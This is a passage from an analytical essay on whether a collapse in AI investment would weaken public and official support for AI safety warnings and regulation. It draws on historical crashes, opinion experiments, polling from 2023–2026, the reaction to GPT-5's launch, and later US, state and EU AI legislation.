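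The dot-com crash is more reassuring for AI ethics critics than for safety advocates, because deepfakes and discrimination would still be visible after an AI bust, just as spam was in 2003. The catastrophe that safety advocates fear has not happened, so they have to persuade people with arguments, early incidents and tests of AI systems.

### What legislators regulated after crashes

Angry investors can get laws passed, as Remmelt hopes. After three large American crashes, Congress mainly regulated finance.

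| Crash | Main laws | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Securities Act and Banking Act (1933), Securities Exchange Act (1934) | What companies must tell investors, share trading, and the separation of commercial from investment banking |
| 2000–02 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act (2002) | Company accounts, auditors, and executives' responsibility for what they report |
| 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act (2010) | Large banks, derivatives, mortgages and consumer lending |

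Radio and electricity shares were among investors' favourites in the 1920s. Congress created the Federal Communications Commission in 1934, but the broadcasting rules largely continued a 1927 law, passed two years before the crash. The closest thing to an exception is a 1935 law that broke up the pyramids of holding companies that controlled much of the electricity industry. It changed who could own power companies and how they raised money, but it did not make electricity safer to use.

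The Sarbanes–Oxley Act was a response to accounting fraud at the energy trader Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. President Bush signed it nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, but more than two years after internet shares peaked. After the crashes of 1929 and 2008, Congress also took well over a year to pass the main laws, and both times a newly elected president had taken office first. Campaigners who expect to win restrictions while AI companies are weak may find that the companies have recovered by the time Congress votes.

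The 2008 case fits the pattern less well. The products that caused the losses, such as mortgage securities and derivatives, were themselves financial, and Congress did regulate them. Legislators seem to regulate whatever they blame for the losses. If they blamed an AI bust on circular deals and hidden debt, they would probably write rules about deals and debt. They would have more reason to regulate AI systems if a failure of those systems had caused the crash.

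Three crashes in one country are a small and convenient sample that leaves out cases like the American railways. Railway speculation helped cause the panic of 1873, and Congress did later regulate the railways. But the 1887 law on rates followed years of complaints from farmers and other shippers about what they paid. In 1893 Congress required safer brakes and couplings, mainly to protect railway workers rather than people who had lost money on the shares. The older equipment had maimed or killed thousands of workers.

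## Experiments and polls on how the public responds to AI warnings

Historical cases cannot separate the effect of a failed warning from everything else that happened at the time. Since 2024, several research groups have tested AI warnings in experiments, which handle this problem better because the researchers decide who hears which warning. Pollsters have also asked Americans about AI often enough to check whether concern fell when talk of a bubble increased in late 2025.

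### Near and distant dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang have come closest to testing whether the date in an AI warning matters. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read about the rapid progress of generative AI and then a forecast that transformative AI would put people out of work. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then answered questions about job losses and three policies: a universal basic income, limits on automation, and public money for retraining.

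People who read forecasts with earlier dates were generally no more worried about job loss and no more supportive of any of the policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading a forecast made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their policy views. When they analyzed the groups separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job losses within the next ten years.

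Oddly, a forecast for 2060 made people worry about the next ten years, while a forecast for 2026 did not. Perhaps people found the distant date believable and dismissed the near ones. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, slightly supports this reading, since it reports that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change people's own views of when job losses would come. Distant dates also seem to fit what many people already think. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 and found that only 28% expected AI ever to do every kind of job as well as people. Most of those who did expect it thought it was more than 20 years away.

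The 2060 result could also be a fluke. Comparing three forecasts with the control group on four questions makes twelve comparisons. If no forecast had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the usual 5% level.

The finding of no effect on policy is more certain. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation between any two groups. A near date might have a smaller effect, but probably not a large one.

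This suggests that safety advocates who name an early date risk being wrong within a few years without gaining measurable public support. But Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, and people may respond differently to a date for human extinction. They also surveyed ordinary adults, while Leicht's argument concerns officials, whom short timelines may have impressed even if they did not move the public. And none of the three dates had passed in March 2024, so the experiment measured what people think of a near date before they can see whether it was right.

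### Extinction and present harms

AI ethics critics complain instead that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, five about its present problems, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

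In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. The second experiment came closest to showing a distraction effect, with readers of the extinction headlines rating the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

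*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the finding applies to individuals. Talk of extinction could still draw money, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms even if no reader's opinion changes.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about existential and present risks formed two separate statistical clusters. If people hold the two concerns separately, a bust could lower their belief in catastrophe without reducing their worry about deepfakes and job losses. But Hoes and Gilardi tested only what happens when a warning raises concern, and nobody has checked whether the concerns stay separate when one falls.

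### Which messages people find compelling

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. Participants saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages each time.

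Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages worked. The ranking therefore cannot show that warnings of extinction have no effect or that they put people off. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could change its average considerably. A message about AI as a therapist, for example, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Participants also said only which messages they found compelling, not whether they would act on them. In focus groups,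 people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the remedy, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and their paper argues for mobilising the public. They acknowledge, however, that the public hasn't rejected the idea of dangerous AI, and cite polls in which about 60% of people consistently say they are concerned about losing control of it. They complain that these people do nothing about their concern. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

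If they are right, a bust would do little damage to campaigns about children, because the chatbots that worry parents are already in use. Campaigns about jobs are more vulnerable, because a plateau in AI progress would make mass unemployment look less likely. People who had predicted it would then face much the same questions as people who had predicted AGI.

A longer and more personal argument may persuade people more than a one-line message. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI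 development would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their initial answers reflected that. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no control group, the second survey came straight after the event, and one of the study's two researchers was the speaker. Some of the audience may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the polling was anonymous.

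Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the common-sense idea that newcomers are the easiest to persuade. News of a crash might just as easily persuade the same newcomers to lower their estimates.

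### Polls on extinction since 2023

Our World in Data calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare. The most useful series for judging belief in catastrophe comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives those for March and June 2025.

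| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in a year and a half without any bust. Nobody knows why, but some of the alarm may have worn off after early 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the first open letters about extinction were in the news. Concern then rose again before the bubble talk of late 2025. A ten-point fall after a future bust could therefore have causes other than the bust.

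YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, concern nationwide was higher than in 2023. Another poll that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

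This partisan gap did not exist in 2023, and it resembles the early stages of the split over global warming. If it widens, what party leaders say after a bust may matter more than whether forecasts failed. A wider gap would also make a single national figure misleading, since a fall among Republicans could cancel out a rise among Democrats.

Other polls give far higher or lower numbers, depending on the wording. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control. Two months later, 77% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Yet in early 2026, only 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so anyone worried about extinction by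 AI should also have worried about extinction by technology. People evidently respond to the wording of the question rather than report a settled estimate, so a pollster who changed the wording after a crash could find a collapse or surge in concern even if opinion hadn't changed.

The polls from autumn 2026 have the same problem. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) took its figure from a Politico poll, which Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) discusses. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Both figures are high, but neither belongs to the series in the table. They also came at an unusual time. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned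 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

### Did concern fall when bubble talk peaked?

Talk of a bubble spread quickly in the autumn of 2025. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, the share who thought AI stocks were in a bubble rose from 41% in September to 54% in October, according to *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On the morning of 18 November, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 500 points as investors worried about AI shares (*When it all comes crashing down*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

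Several pollsters each asked the same question before and after those months. McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the Pew Research Center's yearly figures for people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would reduce job opportunities, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the same poll's question about harm in people's own daily lives.

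| Question | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | McClain and Park | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Bloomberg | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |

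None of the four fell, and three rose by eight points or more. A short dip in November 2025 could have begun and ended between polls. The closest polls on either side of that month are from YouGov (2026), which asked in September 2025 and again in mid-February 2026 what AI would do to jobs and to the economy. The answers did not change significantly. In February, 63% expected fewer jobs, and 45% thought AI's effect on the economy would be mostly negative, while 16% thought it would be mostly positive.

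Poll respondents also didn't answer as if they had learned that AI was weaker than advertised. Someone who thought progress had stalled would have little reason to say AI was moving too quickly, yet many people said this. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January 2026 Fox News survey in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly and only 6% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey the following month, also found majorities who thought AI was advancing too quickly.

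The public may not have taken in the bubble talk at all. Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults that began on 22 December 2025, about a month after the November market fall. In that survey, 74% expected the AI boom to continue in 2026 and only 15% expected a crash. Fund managers were far gloomier, so the polls of that winter may show only that an argument among investors had not reached most people.

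No pollster seems to have asked Americans outright whether AI is a bubble. YouGov came close in February 2026, when 54% said companies were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount, and 4% too little. Some of that 54% may expect the money to be lost because the technology doesn't work, while others may fear what the money will buy if the technology works. If most of the 54% also worry about catastrophe, the public may already separate bad investments from weak technology, but a general dislike of AI companies would produce the same pattern.

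Worry about jobs may explain most of the rise in concern. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%, while the share among those over 65 stayed at 59%. People who worry about jobs are not necessarily closer to accepting the case for AI risk. Their worries would help Remmelt's coalition more than they would reassure Leicht.

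All these polls ended before AI shares began to fall steeply in the last week of October 2026. They cover a period when people talked about a crash and AI models kept improving, so they are mild evidence that talk alone does not weaken public concern.

### Support for regulation, and how much it matters to people

Most Americans favour restraint on AI when pollsters propose it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of American adults supported a stronger measure in 2023, a ban on AI smarter than people. Its survey, AIMS, covers 2021 and 2023, so it cannot show whether support changed during the talk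 of an AI bubble.

Respondents can express this kind of support without giving anything up. Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People who fear AI also seem untroubled by using it. In the October 2025 poll in which most Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of chatbot users said they found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

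A bust could therefore weaken advocates considerably without changing the main poll results. If 86% still wanted safety standards but AI mattered even less to how they voted, a legislator could safely ignore them. Voters may also ask less of the government because they doubt its ability. In Fox News polls, 39% were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36% were in 2026.

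### Surveys of officials

Pollsters survey officials much less often than the public. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that support for regulating AI among local policymakers rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023.

ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably accounts for much of the change. So officials' views can shift by 18 points in about a year when AI visibly succeeds. They might shift back if AI visibly failed, though a financing bust alone would not be that kind of failure. Local officials also differ from the people Leicht has in mind. A county commissioner has probably never attended a briefing on AGI timelines, and so has no earlier predictions to compare with new ones. For national officials, the best available evidence is what they said and did after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many of its users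 in August 2025.

### The experiment nobody has run

No study appears to have tested whether a failed AI forecast, or a fall in AI shares, makes people less likely to believe warnings about AI. Menon and Zhang varied the predicted date but not whether the prediction came true. Hoes and Gilardi added alarming news but did not take any away. The weather experiments included failed forecasts, but only of snow and ice.

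A researcher could run a reasonable version now, and without deceiving anyone, because AI shares really did fall in the autumn of 2026. Suppose 4,000 people read the same short warning about advanced AI from a named scientist, and then one of four news items chosen at random:

- an item that has nothing to do with AI
- a true account of the fall in AI shares
- the same account, plus evidence that AI models had kept improving
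- a true account of an AI forecast that failed, such as I. J. Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000

Afterwards everyone would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years and say how much they trusted scientists who warn of one. They would also say how much they supported two bills, one requiring companies to test whether their models resist human control and the other making companies pay for harm their products cause. Only the second bill is likely to attract people who are angry but don't believe in the danger. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation.

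If Leicht is right, people who read about the market would trust the scientists less and stop supporting the first bill. If people lose trust only because they treat share prices as a measure of progress, the sentence about improving models should restore most of that trust. Remmelt would expect support for the second bill to rise. An ordinary cry-wolf effect should appear mainly in the fourth group, which could also show whether people hold Good's mistake against scientists who had nothing to do with it.

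*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read one of four passages chosen at random. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and another from Stuart Russell, whose argument does not depend on a date. If 2027 ends without AGI, repeating the survey in 2028 could provide a second test. A general change in attitudes to AI should affect reactions to both passages, so if experts responded much less favourably to Aschenbrenner's than before, and Russell's had not lost nearly as much support, the most likely reason would be the passing of 2027 without AGI.

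Experiments like these would probably understate the effect of a severe bust, because reading about a crash affects people much less than losing part of a pension in one. To measure the effect of a real bust, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after it, and compare those who lost money or followed the news with those who did not.

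## How Washington reacted to the disappointment over GPT-5

In August 2025, the heavily promoted GPT-5 disappointed many of its users, and some officials said that warnings about advanced AI had been wrong. This was not a bust, since investment kept growing, but it is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the credibility of those warnings. What the officials said can now be compared with more than a year of lawmaking.

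### The launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. According to Obsolete, Sam Altman had said that it felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every topic and made him feel useless by comparison. Krietzberg reports in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* that Altman called it "very A.G.I.-like" at the press briefing. One computer scientist Krietzberg interviewed that day thought GPT-4.2 would have been a better name.

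OpenAI shut off its older models without warning. GPT-5 was several models, and a program called a router chose which one answered each question. The router malfunctioned at first. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found that people who did not pay to choose a model sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation. Other users missed the warmer personality of the older GPT-4o. OpenAI brought it back within days, and Altman admitted that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

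Many journalists concluded that AI was no longer improving, though GPT-5's cold personality and faulty router were weak evidence of that. *New Scientist* wrote that progress was slowing down, and Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) posed the question in the title of their *Financial Times* article, *Is AI hitting a wall?* Cal Newport made the most careful case in the *New Yorker*, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* He wrote that developers had made GPT-3 and GPT-4 better mainly by building larger models and training them on more text. When that stopped producing big gains, he wrote, they turned to extra training that improved a finished model at particular tasks. *Los Angeles Times* columnist Hiltzik (2025) drew the conclusion most relevant to warnings about AI risk, writing in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* that the perception of AI as a coming threat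 to humanity "came to a screeching halt" on the day of the launch.

The test results showed continued progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures programming tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives METR's figures as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The length grew about 33-fold in the 34 months between the first two models and about 27-fold in the 29 months between the second two. It therefore doubled every 6.7 months in the first period and every 6.1 months in the second, so progress on this measure was slightly faster than before. METR warned that same month that code which passes automatic tests often needs more work before anyone can use it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched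 launch has serious consequences*. But that warning also applies to the earlier models.

The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was less noticeable because users had already seen most of it in the many models that OpenAI and its rivals released in between. They compared GPT-5 with models from a few months earlier.

### The bubble talk that followed

A week after the launch, Altman told reporters over dinner that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", though he also expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. A report from MIT then found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It attributed this to companies' failure to learn and to fit AI into their work rather than to the quality of the models, according to Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*. On 19 August the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5%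 and the software company Palantir 9.4%, Fortune (2025) reported.

This was a dip. Nvidia's shares had reached a new high on the day GPT-5 came out, and Heikkilä and colleagues found little anxiety among investors in Silicon Valley.

### What Sacks and Krishnan wrote

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote "The Doomer narratives were wrong" on X on Saturday 9 August. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) confirms the date. He posted two days after the launch and several days before the bubble talk, so he was not reacting to share prices.

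Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full post, which makes a narrower claim than its most quoted line. Sacks attacked the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models had similar test scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising. He praised the "strong improvement" in their quality, so he was not saying that AI had reached a plateau. He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that a few companies might come to dominate once "the investment super-cycle ends". The *Financial Times* quoted his line that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", without those qualifications.

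Sacks's evidence shows that no company had achieved a take-off by August 2025, but hardly anyone had predicted one that early. *AI 2027* placed its take-off about two years later. The case for AI risk also doesn't depend on a single model becoming dominant. Sacks found it reassuring that five American companies were competing vigorously, but safety advocates consider competition one of the dangers.

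Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". GPT-5 was fair evidence for his view if he meant AGI within months. It was weak evidence about the next five years, because one company's product cannot show what several companies will build by 2030.

### Whether GPT-5 changed anyone's mind

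Heikkilä and colleagues reported that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". Their main example was the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Soon after Sacks's post, Trump made a deal that let Nvidia sell it in China again. A policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute thought the administration's approach probably reflected a different belief about how likely a sudden take-off was.

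GPT-5 is an unlikely cause of these policies because they predate its release in August. Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development in January, and Nvidia had announced in mid-July that the government had promised it licences to sell the H20. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Sacks wrote with two others, came out on 23 July, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The blogger thezvi made this argument at the time in *GPT-5*, calling the botched launch "the latest talking point" for people who had already chosen their course. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted Sacks's message with approval although he was "quite pleased with GPT-5", which suggests the message could persuade people who did not think the model had failed.

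The launch may have had more effect on people without a settled view. Dave Kasten, a safety advocate, wrote that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", though this is one man's impression. Transformer predicted that policymakers would pick up the story and see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent.

Leicht's theory is mainly about officials who had trusted forecasts of rapid progress, and few of them still held office. Heikkilä and colleagues report that many of President Biden's staff had believed AI could become dangerous by the end of the decade. Those staff had left the White House seven months before GPT-5's launch. We can therefore learn from the reaction in August 2025 how opponents used a disappointment, but little about how believers in government would react to one.

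### Laws before and after the launch

If the disappointment had weakened support for AI regulation, decisions made after it should differ from earlier ones. The table compares five policies.

| Policy | Before 7 August 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | The Senate voted 99–1 to drop a long ban on state AI regulation (July 2025) | Congress left an override out of its defence bill, and Trump issued an executive order instead (December 2025) |
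| California's safety law | Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill (September 2024) | Newsom signed SB 53 (September 2025) |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature passed it (June 2025) | Governor Hochul signed it after winning changes that weakened it (December 2025) |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission refused to pause it (July 2025) | The Commission proposed delaying part of it (November 2025) |
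| Sales of H20 chips to China | The government promised Nvidia licences (July 2025) | Trump agreed to the sales in return for 15% of the revenue (August 2025) |

California moved towards regulation, New York and the EU moved somewhat away from it, and the two federal policies hardly changed direction. The arguments people made in public are better evidence of what caused these outcomes than the dates of the decisions.

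Newsom signed SB 53 less than eight weeks after GPT-5's launch. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, defined as events that kill or injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026). Developers write their own standards and then have to follow them. While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California should treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed a European code of practice, Transformer reported. OpenAI was objecting to duplicate rules. It could hardly have told Newsom that its models were too weak to need regulating while telling investors the opposite, and other AI companies would have the same difficulty.

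In New York, Hochul had reasons to change the RAISE Act that didn't depend on anyone thinking AI had stalled. She wanted it to resemble California's law so that companies would face similar rules in both states. The changes followed months of industry lobbying, and Trump had just signed his order against state AI laws, which gave her another reason to compromise.

The European case fits the theory best, because the Commission changed its mind between July and November. It proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. But it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. Before GPT-5 came out, dozens of European companies had already asked for a two-year pause. The Commission also left in place the duties most relevant to catastrophe, those on makers of the most powerful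 general models, which had begun to apply five days before the launch. If officials had concluded that advanced AI was overhyped, those duties would have been a more natural target.

Supporters of a federal override mostly argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. This argument depends on AI being very important. Sacks could make it while doubting AGI, but an official who thought AI was a bubble would have little reason to override state laws for it. Even some people close to the White House wanted companies to do more in return for an override. Transformer reported that Dean Ball, who had just left his job at the White House, said in August 2025 that companies should not escape state laws just by publishing a few safety documents.

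### Congress from 2025 to 2026

Congress remained interested in AI after GPT-5. In the week after the launch, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation. At the end of September, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the government test the most advanced AI systems for dangers that include loss of human control. Hawley's anger about chatbots evidently did not distract him from his concern about superintelligence. But he and Blumenthal were the bill's only sponsors when it was introduced, so it is weak evidence of the views of Congress as a whole.

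By March 2026 the White House had also softened its position. Dispatches attributes this to public discontent with technology companies before the midterm elections, and notes that Trump's plan now included some protection for children and for people facing higher electricity bills. The plan still sought to override state laws, and neither concession addressed catastrophic risks from AI.

Proposals about advanced AI followed the disappointment over GPT-5. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of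 state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Neither the House Democrats nor the safety group objected on the grounds that AI had been oversold.

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), and Senate leaders were negotiating a stronger one. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety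 tests. The draft would also override state laws.

One of the three negotiators is Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. In August 2025 he was reportedly preparing a bill to let companies apply for exemptions from regulation. Thirteen months later he wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological and nuclear threats. He may want a federal law mainly to replace state laws, but he was evidently not embarrassed to talk of catastrophe a year after Sacks had declared the doomers wrong.

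More capable models had arrived by then. Dispatches reports that Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. In the autumn, several AI companies' leaders called for slower development. The midterms then gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) suggests the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, and reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

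### Weaknesses of the comparison

Nobody can tell whether Congress would have acted sooner if GPT-5 had impressed everyone. Thirteen months passed between Sacks's post and the reports of the Senate draft, and the launch may have caused some of that delay. The reasons legislators give in public are also incomplete evidence. A legislator who privately decided that AGI was hype might stop returning an advocate's calls, and could vote against a bill without mentioning GPT-5.

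The other influences were large and included a president who already opposed regulation, heavy lobbying, the scandals over children and chatbots, and an approaching election. Several began before the launch or within weeks of it, so a before-and-after table cannot separate their effects.

The episode counts against the strongest version of the cry-wolf prediction, in which any public disappointment quickly ends support for safety laws. California passed such a law while journalists were still asking whether AI progress had stalled. The episode also shows how quickly opponents can use a disappointment, since Sacks did so within two days. It cannot show what a bust would do, because investors had lost almost nothing and no legislator had to answer to voters whose pensions had shrunk.

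The disappointment also didn't last. In January 2026 Willison, a programmer who follows new models closely, called two models released around November an "inflection point", after which AI could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. When those models came out, anyone who had believed in a plateau since August had done so for about three months. Hochul took about twice that long to sign the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. If a plateau lasted for years, a governor or committee chair could let a bill like that expire without having to explain why.

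## How AI safety advocates answered claims of a plateau or overhype, 2024–2026

The release of GPT-5 was one of several occasions between 2024 and 2026 when commentators declared that AI had stalled or that its promoters had oversold it. Safety advocates responded by disputing the claims, arguing that the danger was separate from the hype, welcoming the prospect of a delay, or revising their forecasts. Individual advocates often gave two or three of these replies at once, though some are hard to reconcile.

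### Talk of a bust in summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, commentators noted that AI companies had delayed new models, that few popular products had appeared, and that freely available models made it harder to charge for the best ones. In August, Kelsey Piper (2024), a senior writer at Vox, replied that many of them misunderstood the technology or expected products too soon, but she also described how a bust could happen even if neither mistake was involved. The next models might cost a billion dollars to train and still fail to solve the difficult problems that would justify the price. Investors would then lose money and start-ups would close, but developers would keep making existing models cheaper and more reliable.

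Piper argued that the case for AI safety would survive this because it rests on the danger of systems that nobody has built yet and, in principle, had never depended on the excitement of the previous few years. Even Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and perhaps the best-known critic of today's language models, told her that superintelligence was possible but would probably need a new approach.

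She still expected a bust to have a huge effect on attitudes. She wrote that many people took "AI safety" to mean the claim that superintelligent systems would arrive within a few years, so if the systems did not arrive, people would conclude that nobody had needed AI safety. She wanted them to be glad of the extra time instead. Many people she knew who worried about AI were hoping for a slowdown because it would allow more time.

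She therefore favored only modest oversight. She thought the next generation of models probably would not be dangerous, but that the chance they would be was large enough to justify some oversight. After a disappointing model, that position is easier to defend than a demand for emergency measures.

### The "wall" of late 2024

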